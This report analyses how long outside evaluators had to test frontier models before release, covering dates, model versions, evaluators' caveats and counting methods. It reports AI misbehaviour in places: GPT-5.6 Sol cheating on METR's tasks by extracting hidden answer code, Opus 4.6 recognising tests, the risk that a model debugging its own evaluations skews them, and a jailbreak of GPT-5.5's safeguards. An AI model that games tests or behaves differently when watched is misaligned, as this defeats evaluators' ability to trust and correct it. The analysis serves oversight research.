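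Subtracting the dates would give a testing time of zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although UK AISI had an early version for a week. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result would be nearly three times as long as UK AISI spent testing it.

The date also seems to mark different events, even at one company. For Sonnet 4.5 it is 29 September, which is probably just the launch date, since Anthropic is unlikely to have finalized the model on the day it launched. For Opus 4.5 it is 1 November, which can't be the launch date but may be the day Anthropic finalized the model. If so, the final version existed 12 days before UK AISI started work. UK AISI could then have tested the released model, but this wouldn't show that Anthropic sent that version.

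Even when a date does mark the freeze, the developer may spend the following days on safeguards, preparing its servers or waiting for a convenient launch day rather than on testing. It may also have done most of its testing on earlier checkpoints. The freeze date is still useful as a bound, as it was for Heron.

A model can also change after launch while keeping its name. OpenAI released an improved o1 on 17 December 2024, twelve days after the original, and stated that the system card didn't cover it. Someone who tested "o1" that Christmas might have had either version. Comparisons with older models in later system cards raise a similar problem. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with older models, it used scores from recent versions of those models and warned that they might differ slightly from scores in earlier cards. An analyst who uses one of those scores to fill a gap in an older model's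 record may be describing a version that didn't exist when that model launched.

### Variants launched on another variant's results

Sometimes a developer releases a variant without repeating all the tests on it. GPT-5's "pro" setting used the same underlying model as gpt-5-thinking but spent more computing on each answer, working along several lines in parallel. OpenAI treated the results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" and didn't rerun its safety evaluations on the pro setting. It made an exception for biology because gpt-5-thinking was already close to the company's "High" risk threshold in that area, and the extra computing could raise the scores.

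OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.5 Pro, and the tests it did repeat show how much a proxy's score can differ. On a set of biochemistry questions, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro scored 39.26%. GPT-5.5 had improved on its predecessor by 1.35 percentage points, so changing the setting raised the score about five times as much as changing the model.

On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.67%, just above the expert baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 fell below it. OpenAI later described this test as having 60 questions, which would mean Pro answered 49 correctly, one more than the 48 needed to match the baseline. The result had no effect on the safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as a High biological risk, but one question could matter for a model just under such a threshold.

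With GPT-5.6, OpenAI carried results over in the other direction, from a stronger model to weaker ones. It tested Sol's hacking ability and concluded that the model did not reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest risk level. It applied that conclusion to Terra and Luna, the family's two smaller models, because they had scored lower than Sol on tests such as OpenAI's internal hacking challenges.

This is a better argument than the one for the pro settings. If the strongest model can't do something dangerous, weaker ones probably can't either, whereas a result for a standard setting doesn't rule out that the model could do more with more computing. The argument depends on Sol being the strongest at the task in question. It apparently was in hacking, but on the laboratory questions Terra had the highest score of the three, 84.1%, once OpenAI allowed for refusals. OpenAI thought that this test might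 have become too easy to separate its best models, so the result may be noise, but it is a reason to check which model is strongest in each subject.

Safeguard test results carry over between models less easily than ability results. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced monitors that watch a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. It used them for Sol and Terra but not for Luna, so a jailbreak test on Sol is weak evidence of how well Luna is protected. SecureBio, Irregular, METR, UK AISI and Apollo Research ran the card's main outside evaluations of ability, also on Sol. An analyst should enter those testing windows under Sol and mark Terra and Luna as relying on its results, instead of giving all three models the same testing time.

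### Do small late changes matter?

OpenAI explained most clearly in the o1 card why it carried over test results from a near-final checkpoint to the release. Both versions had the same base model, and the late training was "incremental" and made the model better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI therefore judged that the earlier results on dangerous capabilities still applied.

This is plausible for knowledge, since a model is unlikely to learn virology from a little extra training on formatting. But a test of dangerous capabilities also depends on whether the model does what the tester asks, as o1's hacking results show. The near-final checkpoint solved 13% of the university-level challenges, against 25% for o1-preview, the model it was meant to replace. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and it then improved o1's instruction-following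 before release.

The released o1 may therefore have been better at hacking than the card suggests, but OpenAI's overall rating would probably have been the same. If the late training had closed the whole gap with o1-preview, o1 would have roughly matched a model that OpenAI had also rated a low cybersecurity risk. Applying a tested version's broad rating to the released version is safer than applying its score, provided that the model is well short of the next threshold.

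The obvious way to test the argument is to run identical tests on both versions, with enough attempts to tell a real difference from luck, and publish both sets of scores. Results can change even when the model's name stays the same. In the GPT-5.5 card, UK AISI's figure for that model was one success in ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. In the GPT-5.6 card, the figure for GPT-5.5 on what appears to be the same simulation was two in ten. The later test may have used a different version or different settings, but luck alone could easily explain the change.

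A developer should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. OpenAI had such a rule for its biochemistry questions: a 30% jump between models would have led to further investigation. A rule for late changes would need a much lower threshold, since two checkpoints of one model should differ far less than two generations of models.

Comparing scores wouldn't be enough to test safeguards, because a repaired system can block every old attack and still fail against a new one. Evaluators would need to look for new attacks on the final configuration, for longer than it took them to get past the previous one. For GPT-5.5, that would have meant more than six hours of expert work, which could have fitted into a few days if UK AISI had received a working version.

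## What do evaluators' complaints about limited time show?

Evaluators often warn that they had little time, that their results are preliminary or that they left a test out. When a developer gives no dates, these caveats may be the only public sign of how the testing went, and critics quote them as proof that the developer rushed. Sometimes the developer did rush, but an evaluator may also add a caveat because the model was hard to test or the evaluator's own tools were weak.

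| Caveat | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A stated duration | Ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 | The length of one evaluator's access or work |
| A test left undone | No check of GPT-5.5's final safeguards | A gap in the testing, whatever the cause |
| A result given only as a lower limit | o1-preview's ability to work alone | The model can do at least this much |
| A refusal to draw a conclusion | The alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 | This evaluator's tests were not informative enough |

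An analyst can record a testing time directly only when the evaluator states a duration. The analyst can connect other caveats to time only if the evaluator gives time as the reason, and evaluators often give a different reason or none.

### Durations and missing tests

METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, for ten business days, or two calendar weeks, and used it to run five tasks. METR didn't give the dates of this access. UK AISI states in Anthropic's system card that its testing of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, took three working days. That figure covers active testing, so the access window may have been longer.

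Even a vague duration can set a minimum for how long testing took. METR wrote that most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a single week, so the whole evaluation took longer, by an unknown amount. In the opening of its report, reproduced in PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, METR wrote that it failed to find significant evidence of dangerous autonomous abilities. A week's search can support that careful wording, but it would be much weaker support for a claim that the model had no such abilities.

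METR got access to GPT-4.5 a week before release, according to its own summary, so its seven days with the model must have lasted until about the launch.

Anthropic described the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as short notice, which refers to how much warning the evaluators had, not how long they had to test. The two can vary independently. For example, an evaluator could get a day's warning before a month of access. With Sonnet 4.5 the access was brief too, since UK AISI received an early snapshot only a week before launch. Little warning makes a brief window worse because the evaluator has less chance to prepare.

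Lack of time is only one of many reasons evaluators leave tests undone. UK AISI couldn't check GPT-5.5's final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem. It tested Opus 4.6 in a limited number of scenarios where the model might sabotage safety research, and didn't test other ways a misaligned model could cause harm. It gave no reason for the narrow scope, so an analyst can record those other risks as untested by UK AISI but can't attribute the gap to lack of time.

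### Why METR set no upper limit for o1-preview

METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. That caveat matters more than the finding, because a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most it can do. A low score rules out a dangerous ability only if nobody could easily raise the score.

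METR had reason to think that somebody could get higher scores from the models. A small amount of work on the software that let them act as agents had already raised their scores substantially, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the models seemed strong at reasoning and planning. An evaluator can start to estimate an upper limit only when further improvements stop helping, and METR hadn't reached that point when its access ended, after six days with o1-preview.

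This caveat is the best evidence on record that an evaluator had too little time. OpenAI's card tied the missing limit to the period in which METR had access, and METR still had specific work to do on improving the software. But we can't tell from it how many more days METR needed. Two more weeks might have been enough, or the scores might have kept rising for months.

Developers face the same problem even though their access to the model isn't limited. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the company's standard tools. Testing with only the standard tools would have understated what the model could do.

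A cap on tokens can also make a test score only a lower limit on what a model can do. More days of access would not have improved GPT-5.5's scores on UK AISI's hacking tasks unless the institute had also raised its cap.

### Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no serious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial new experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. In a statement written with Anthropic, Apollo warns that the testing is not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

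Apollo gave limited time as a reason, but time was a problem only because its existing tests had stopped working. People often leave this out when they shorten the explanation to "Apollo didn't have enough time". Apollo also didn't say what day it stopped, or whether the obstacle was Anthropic's launch date or the effort of building new experiments. An analyst can use the two January dates as the start of access to each checkpoint, but can't calculate a duration from them.

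UK AISI tested the same model and did report results, after only three working days. It found no sabotage of safety research. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. Three days was evidently enough to test several models and find a large difference between them.

The problem that stopped Apollo, the model's awareness of being evaluated, remained after three days. In UK AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, far less often than older models. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI published its findings with a warning that this awareness complicated them, while Apollo, which had similar evidence, published a warning without a formal finding.

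More time might not have made Apollo's assessment conclusive. In a progress report from the month Opus 4.6 launched, METR (2026) wrote that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better then. Highly realistic simulations might solve this problem, but METR wasn't sure they were feasible. If they aren't, an evaluator could have months of access and still be unable to draw a conclusion from behaviour alone.

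### What an evaluator can do in one to three weeks

Charnock and colleagues give the fullest general account of what evaluators can do with short access. They say that one to three weeks is enough to use basic prompts, public benchmarks and standard red-teaming methods, and to get a rough idea of what a model can do. Evaluators then have no time for new tests or re-runs, and they usually can't adapt old tests or build custom software for the model. Some of these claims have more evidence behind them than others.

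The paper's claims about duration have the best support. It cites Anthropic's system cards for the claim that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper is slightly inconsistent on this, since Apollo and UK AISI had "less than a week" with Sonnet 4.5 according to a footnote.

The list of what evaluators can't do has some support. Charnock and colleagues cite one METR document for it, and METR's experience with o1-preview fits it well. For the claim that more time could lead to clearer conclusions, they cite a joint report by US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) on tests of a version of o1 in biology, hacking and software development. That report describes only one evaluation, so it can't show whether longer access would have changed the results.

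The broadest claim, that short access often reveals only obvious vulnerabilities, is a judgement. Charnock and colleagues based their categories on public reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and they acknowledge that evaluators' actual access may differ from what the public documents suggest. They didn't compare evaluators who had one week with a model to evaluators who had six. A developer could test the claim by giving two teams the same checkpoint for different lengths of time.

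At least one case fits poorly with evaluators' complaints about limited time: UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was a serious finding from very little work. A short test can show that a danger exists, since one success is enough, but it is much less able to show that a danger is absent, because the evaluator may have missed the method that works. Short access therefore weakens reassuring results most, and developers rely on those results when they release a model.

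Charnock and colleagues also describe ways for evaluators to learn more in a short testing period. A developer could share more of its own test results, or let evaluators see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which would give them statistically more reliable results from fewer attempts. An evaluator with two weeks and such access might learn more than one with four weeks and only the model's answers. Longer access can also make results less accurate, because the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluator works on an old version.

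### Does a complaint mean that the developer rushed?

Evaluators nearly always want more time, and they lose nothing by asking for it. Researchers in any field could name another experiment they would have liked to run. METR calls many of its evaluations "preliminary", including those of o1-preview, Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also used the word for its report on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which it tested after their public release. The word "preliminary" by itself is therefore very weak evidence of a rushed launch.

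No developer set a deadline for the DeepSeek and Qwen report, which METR lists as an evaluation without company involvement. METR still chose to spend only about one workday per model on elicitation, and warned that better software might get much more out of the models. It also had trouble giving one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, a larger token budget because the service it ran on was unreliable. If METR had written the same warnings about an unreleased OpenAI model, many readers would have blamed OpenAI's schedule.

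A complaint is more convincing if the evaluator can name something that extra time would have changed. METR could do this for o1-preview, because scores were still rising, and Apollo could name new experiments for Opus 4.6. An analyst can't check a general remark about limited time in the same way.

Developers' complaints about their own schedules also deserve more weight, since developers have little reason to advertise haste. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it, and that hurried staff might accept code they didn't fully understand. It didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. The admission is good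 evidence that Anthropic's staff were in a hurry, but it doesn't show how many days they had or which tests, if any, they skipped.

The absence of a complaint is even harder to interpret. UK AISI listed several limitations of its work on Opus 4.6, including rare behaviour it could have missed and scenarios it hadn't tried. It didn't list having three working days as a limitation. A reader who searched only for complaints would conclude that UK AISI had enough time, but UK AISI may have thought the limitation was obvious from the number of days.

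Evaluators sometimes publish no report in which they could complain about limited time. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, but METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for that model. A count of complaints across many launches would therefore depend on how much evaluators published as well as how much time they had.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, where time was not the main problem

METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three very different estimates from the same data, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

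| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's three estimates differ in how they treat attempts in which Sol cheated, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure makes the estimate too low if Sol could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success makes it too high if Sol couldn't have. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

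More time might have helped somewhat. METR could have closed the loopholes and rerun the tasks with reworded instructions, since it suspects that the wording affects how often a model cheats. But METR didn't blame a lack of time, and running the same tasks unchanged for another month would have produced more cheating to classify. The highest figure was also well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so METR would have needed harder tasks.

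METR still concluded that Sol was unlikely to be far ahead of other leading models or able to fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Access to OpenAI's information probably helped METR reach that conclusion more than extra days with the model would have. METR also worried that further training might teach models to hide misbehaviour better. It wrote that outsiders can't check for this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

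In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. It drew on METR's tests of public models, where evaluators have no launch date to meet. A caveat about measurement in a report on an unreleased model may therefore reflect this general problem, and an analyst should count it as evidence of a short testing window only if the report links it to limited time.

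### How confidentiality and review can filter complaints

An evaluator that had too little time may not be free to say so. METR (2026) explained in a post on confidentiality that the timeline for evaluating an unreleased model is in its most restricted category of information. Only the researchers directly involved may know the timeline, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model counts as a possible slip, because it helps outsiders guess which models METR has access to.

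These rules protect developers' secrets, and without them METR would probably get less access. Missing dates are also a normal result of these rules, not a sign that the dates would embarrass anyone. METR can publish a duration later, as it did for Opus 5.5, but until then, staff who thought the window was too short couldn't tell a reporter how long it was.

Developers can also influence the finished report. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the review changed no conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

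METR negotiated more freedom for a broader exercise earlier in the year, which looked at the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact information about itself or leave the exercise without anyone announcing it. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

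METR also said that, because it needed good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. A remark that a company had allowed too few days might easily be such a claim, because "too few" is a matter of opinion. METR gave no example of leaving out a complaint about time, so this effect is possible but not documented.

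Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. By November, METR at least had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Most reports on a single model have no such table, so readers can't tell whether the draft included a complaint about limited time.

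Some awkward caveats remain after review. OpenAI reported in its own system card that METR couldn't find an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities, and Anthropic reported in its card that Apollo refused to assess Opus 4.6. A developer has more reason to remove a complaint than to add one, so a complaint in the developer's own card is fairly strong evidence that the evaluator meant it.

A caveat can also disappear without anyone censoring it. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR states that it worked for ten business days and calls its evaluation "preliminary". In the executive summary of the same card, Anthropic wrote only that external testing had "produced findings consistent with" its own view of the model's research abilities. Someone who read only the executive summary would miss both caveats.

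## How are the dates turned into a range with stated error?

An analyst who picks one likely date for the start of testing and another for the end gets a single number that looks more certain than it is. It's better to calculate the shortest and longest testing times that the evidence allows, in five steps:

1. Decide which window to measure, for which evaluator and which version of the model.
2. Copy every dated statement word for word, with its source.
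3. Turn each statement into an earliest and a latest possible date.
4. Calculate the shortest and longest duration, and check both against a calendar.
5. Publish the range with the assumptions behind it.

Copying the exact words lets another analyst who reads "early March" differently redo the calculation, which they couldn't do from a converted figure such as "about 2.5 months".

### The formulas

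Let *a* be the day an evaluator first got access, *z* the day of its last test and *r* the day of the release. Then:

- access window = *r* − *a*
- active testing period = *z* − *a*

Subtracting *a* from *z* assumes that testing began on the day of access. If the evaluator disclosed the date of its first test, *a* should be that date. For Heron's outside evaluator, the date of the first test gives 10 days, while the access date would give 17. If the date of the first test is unknown, *z* − *a* is the maximum length of testing.

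When the dates are uncertain, each one becomes a pair. Suppose that *a* lies between *a*₁ and *a*₂, and *z* between *z*₁ and *z*₂. Testing was shortest if it started as late and ended as early as possible, and longest if it started early and ended late:

- shortest active period = *z*₁ − *a*₂
- longest active period = *z*₂ − *a*₁

The access window works the same way, with *r* in place of *z*. The uncertainties add up, so a start date that could be off by nine days and an end date that could be off by five give a range 14 days wide. If the range is for pre-release testing, *z*₂ can't be later than the release.

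When a source gives a start date and a duration, the end date lies between the earliest start plus the shortest duration and the latest start plus the longest duration. Other sources give only a relative date, such as access "four weeks before release". The access window is then four weeks long, within rounding error. Uncertainty about the release date shouldn't widen this range, because the start date shifts with the release date.

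Each range gives a lower and an upper limit, which hold only if the assumptions do. It isn't a confidence interval like the ones METR reports for its time horizons, and the middle of the range is no more likely than the ends. Writing 64 to 73 days as "68.5 ± 4.5" would lead many readers to think that 68 or 69 days is the best guess.

Vague wording needs a fixed conversion that the analyst applies to every model. One reasonable set is:

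| Wording | Range |
|---|---|
| "Early March" | 1 to 10 March |
| "Mid-September" | 11 to 20 September |
| "Late June" | 21 to 30 June |
| "A week" | 4 to 10 days |
| "Three weeks" | 18 to 24 days |
| "A number of weeks" | 14 days or more, with no maximum |

According to miclchen, Google DeepMind used the last phrase to describe outside testers' access to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The phrase gives only a minimum, so an analyst who entered three or four weeks in a chart would be guessing.

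### Which days to count

Subtracting one date from another, including in a spreadsheet, leaves out the first day. Most modern legal systems also leave out the day of the event that starts a time limit, according to Max-EuP 2012's *Computation of Time Limits*, an encyclopedia entry on European private law. But Excel's function for working days, NETWORKDAYS, counts both the first and the last day, so an analyst who uses a spreadsheet to count both calendar days and working days can easily mix the two rules without noticing.

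Business days also depend on whose holidays apply. Under *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council* (1971), the holidays that count are those of the member state or EU institution where somebody has to act. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers acts of the Council and the Commission, so it can guide the reading of a voluntary code only by analogy. It also has no rule for an evaluator in California, so the sensible choice there is the calendar of the place where the evaluator works.

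Counting on a calendar is the only safe way to convert between calendar days and business days, because multiplying calendar days by five sevenths works for whole weeks but not for short windows. Eight calendar days can include five or six business days, depending on the weekday they start. Twenty business days span 26 calendar days if they start on a Monday and 28 if they start on any other weekday, counting both ends and assuming no holidays.

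### GPT-4o: a vague start and a late finish

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o system card that outside red-teamers had access from "early March" 2024. The model launched on 13 May. If "early" means 1 to 10 March, the red-teamers had access for 64 to 73 days before launch.

The upper limit is firmer than the lower one because "early March" can't start before 1 March, but where it ends is unclear. The range is 67 to 73 days if "early" means the first week, and 59 to 73 days if it means the first half of the month. The estimate of about 2.5 months by miclchen is roughly 76 days, slightly above the 73-day maximum. Rounding probably explains the difference, since 1 March to 13 May is two months and 12 days.

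Red-teaming continued until "late June", after the launch. Counted from first access, it lasted between 103 days (10 March to 21 June) and 121 days (1 March to 30 June). The range is 18 days wide because the start and end dates are each uncertain by nine days. Between 39 and 48 of those days came after the launch, so counting the whole period as pre-release testing would overstate the length of that testing by about six weeks.

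Whether the June work counts as pre-release depends on the product. In the last of four phases, red-teamers used the voice mode in OpenAI's iPhone app, which OpenAI still called a limited alpha (an early trial with few users) in the card dated 8 August. 13 May is therefore the wrong release date for calculating how long OpenAI tested the voice mode, which needs its own record ending on the day its first users got it.

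Most red-teamers also had much less than 64 days before the launch. OpenAI worked with more than 100 of them, but only 10 took part in the first phase, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. OpenAI didn't date the phases, so 64 to 73 days is the window for the earliest testers and a maximum for everyone else.

Time zones and public holidays make little difference. A one-day error is small next to the nine-day uncertainty about "early March", and no single list of holidays would fit red-teamers from 29 countries.

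### Claude Opus 4.5: three readings of "8 days"

UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025, and its testing "lasted 8 days", according to the statement Anthropic published in the system card. The end date calculated earlier, 20 or 21 November, assumes calendar days. If UK AISI meant business days, testing would have ended later.

| Reading of "8 days" | Last day of testing | Days after 13 November |
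|---|---|---|
| Calendar days, counting 13 November | Thursday 20 November | 7 |
| Calendar days, starting the day after | Friday 21 November | 8 |
| Business days, counting 13 November | Monday 24 November | 11 |
| Business days, starting the day after | Tuesday 25 November | Impossible |

Anthropic launched the model on 24 November with UK AISI's conclusions already in the card, which rules out the 25th. Britain has no public holidays in this period, so the other dates need no adjustment.

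Testing could have ended on the 24th, because 5 p.m. in London is 9 a.m. in California and UK AISI could have finished its eighth business day around the start of Anthropic's. But UK AISI would then have had to write up its conclusions and send them to Anthropic within hours of the last test. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI specified "working days", which is weak evidence that plain "days" meant calendar days here. The range is therefore 7 to 11 days, and 7 or 8 is much more likely.

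The access window is harder to establish. It was at least 11 days, from 13 to 24 November, because UK AISI must have had access by the time it started testing, and it may have had some earlier. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the same tests in more detail and mention that they designed some scenarios after trying an earlier checkpoint. They don't date that checkpoint, so the record should read "11 days or more".

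The eight days don't cover all the experiments in that paper either. Souly and colleagues used Opus 4.5 itself for one comparison because the preview version wasn't available, which suggests that they ran it after the launch. An analyst who estimated the length of testing from the amount of work in the paper would include some post-release work.

The card also shows that UK AISI had an early snapshot rather than the released version. The date in the model's name had left this unclear. Anthropic reported that the final version refused legitimate requests somewhat less often than the snapshot, and that its output somewhat more often included remarks that it might be in a test.

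CAISI's work on the same model needs a separate record. Its testers had a one-week window that included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, so the red-teaming lasted between two days and the whole week. Anthropic didn't say which week it was, so an analyst can enter a duration but not the dates.

### GPT-5: 17, 20 or 21 business days

METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, according to the timeline that miclchen quotes. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Even with exact dates, the calculated length of testing depends on where the count stops and whether it includes the first day.

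| End of the count | Calendar days after 10 July | Business days, counting 10 July | Business days, not counting 10 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August, preliminary results | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| 6 August, the day before launch | 27 | 20 | 19 |
| 7 August, launch | 28 | 21 | 20 |

The EU's Code of Practice uses 20 business days as a yardstick for most evaluations. From the same GPT-5 timeline, a critic could honestly report 16 business days and a defender 21.

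Holidays can also change the result. METR and OpenAI are both based in California, and the United States had no holidays between 10 July and 7 August, so the table's figures need no correction. But the national holidays of France (14 July) and Belgium (21 July) both fell on a Monday in 2025, so under either country's calendar there were 19 business days before launch instead of 20.

For the time METR spent on its evaluation, 1 August is the best end date, because OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same three weeks as METR. The end date of METR's usable access is unknown, because neither organization has disclosed whether METR kept its access after sharing the preliminary results. Usable access therefore lasted 17 to 21 business days, counting 10 July, and this range doesn't establish whether it met the 20-day yardstick.

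Two of GPT-5's dates, 10 July and 1 August, also come from a secondary source, miclchen's quotation of METR's report. METR's list of reports confirms that METR published the report on 7 August, and OpenAI's card has the same date. The record should name miclchen as the source of the first two dates until somebody has checked METR's original.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: how long was "two weeks"?

METR published an unusually full timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in a report that describes the evaluation as taking place over two weeks.

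| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| Wednesday 5 | METR gets access to that checkpoint with its reasoning visible |
| Friday 7 | METR gets another checkpoint |
| Tuesday 11 | METR learns that the checkpoint of 7 November is the final one |
| Wednesday 12 | METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests |
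| Friday 14 | METR shares a preliminary report with OpenAI |
| Wednesday 19 | OpenAI releases the model and METR publishes its report |

Counting to a release on 19 November, the access window was 15 days for any version of the model and 12 days for the final checkpoint. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) is dated 18 November. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025), is dated the 19th and describes the model as available "today", so the 19th is the better choice. OpenAI may have dated the card a day early, or published both late on the 18th in California, when it was already the 19th in universal time. Using the card's date would shorten each window by a day.

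METR didn't disclose the date of its last test. It collected the report's results for the final checkpoint after the warning on 12 November, and the report was published on 19 November, so the last test was no earlier than the 12th and no later than the 19th. The evaluation therefore took between 8 and 15 days from first access to last test.

A narrower range needs more assumptions. The preliminary report suggests that METR tested until about 14 November, which gives 10 days. Two full weeks from 4 November would end on the 18th, which gives 14 days. But METR may have called the shorter period "two weeks" because it ran from a Tuesday to the Friday of the following week, which is two working weeks minus one Monday. The phrase is therefore weaker evidence that testing continued after 14 November than the ten-day gap alone made it seem. A range of 10 to 14 days is reasonable if the analyst states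 these assumptions.

The bug matters more than the choice between 10 and 14 days. After the warning, METR had at most two days to collect results from the final checkpoint before its preliminary report, and at most seven before the launch. The earlier days were still useful, because METR had used the early checkpoint to find broken tasks and try some of its longest ones. But a reader who saw only "two weeks" would greatly overestimate how long METR could have spent measuring the final version.

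Counting both ends, 4 to 18 November includes 11 weekdays, or 10 business days without Veterans Day, a US federal holiday on Tuesday 11 November. But METR heard about the final checkpoint on the holiday, so at least some people were working. A count of business days may therefore differ from the number of days people actually worked.

### A record for one evaluation

A dataset should have one record for each combination of model and evaluator. If all the evaluators of a model share a record, the earliest start and the latest finish can combine into a window that no evaluator had. For METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the record would look like this:

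| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and developer | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI |
| Evaluator | METR |
| Versions tested | Early checkpoint and final checkpoint |
| First access | 4 November 2025 for the early checkpoint, 7 November for the final one (METR) |
| First test | Not disclosed |
| Preliminary results | 14 November (METR) |
| Last test | Between 12 and 19 November, inferred from METR's timeline and publication date |
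| Release | 19 November, first public release (OpenAI) |
| Access window | 15 days, or 12 for the final checkpoint |
| First access to last test | 8 to 15 days, probably 10 to 14 |
| Duration in the source's words | "Two weeks" (METR) |
| Business days | 10 from 4 to 18 November, counting both ends and using US federal holidays |
| Counting rule for calendar days | Later date minus earlier date |
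| Assumptions | The 10-day figure assumes testing until the preliminary report, and the 14-day figure assumes a literal two weeks |
| Open questions | Date of the last test, and why the system card is dated 18 November |
| Notes | Results for the final checkpoint come from tests after the bug warning of 12 November |

The record should mark the entry for the last test as an inference, so that a later disclosure can replace it. It should also give the date when the analyst last checked the card, since cards can change often. Anthropic edited the Opus 4.5 card on three different days in the two weeks after launch.

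An undisclosed date or duration should be recorded as "not disclosed", never as zero. A spreadsheet would include a zero in averages, and readers could take it to mean that nobody had tested the model.

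## Where do sources conflict, and what is missing?

The record for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was fairly easy to fill in because METR published a timeline and OpenAI didn't contradict it. For other models, the developer and the evaluator may give different figures, or neither may give any.

### o3 and o4-mini: 15 days or three weeks?

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. In their system card, OpenAI (2024) wrote that METR's work on earlier checkpoints "spanned 15 days". (The card's web page has the wrong publication date, 1 March 2024.) METR, as miclchen quotes it, wrote that it did the work "over only three weeks". If "three weeks" means 18 to 24 days, rounding alone can't explain the difference. There are several other possible explanations:

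- **OpenAI counted business days.** Three working weeks contain exactly 15 of them.
- **OpenAI and METR timed different things.** OpenAI may have counted only the days when METR was running the models, while METR included preparation, analysis and writing.
- **They counted different versions.** OpenAI wrote that outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it described METR's work as covering only the earlier ones. Any days METR spent on the launch candidates would make its own total longer.
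- **METR used "three weeks" loosely.** Any period of 15 calendar days touches three calendar weeks.
- **One of them made a mistake.**

The business-day explanation fits the arithmetic best, but OpenAI's earlier use of "days" counts against it. METR's "7 days" with GPT-4.5 two months before were evidently calendar days, since they began a week before release. It's somewhat more likely that the two organisations timed different things, since METR's phrase refers to "the work reported here", which could include analysis.

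The dates of METR's first access and last test would probably settle the question. METR published its report on 16 April, so 15 calendar days of work must have started by 1 April, and a full three weeks by 26 March. If METR got its first checkpoint on 30 March, for example, it can't have tested for a full three weeks. OpenAI could also settle the question by saying which kind of day it counted.

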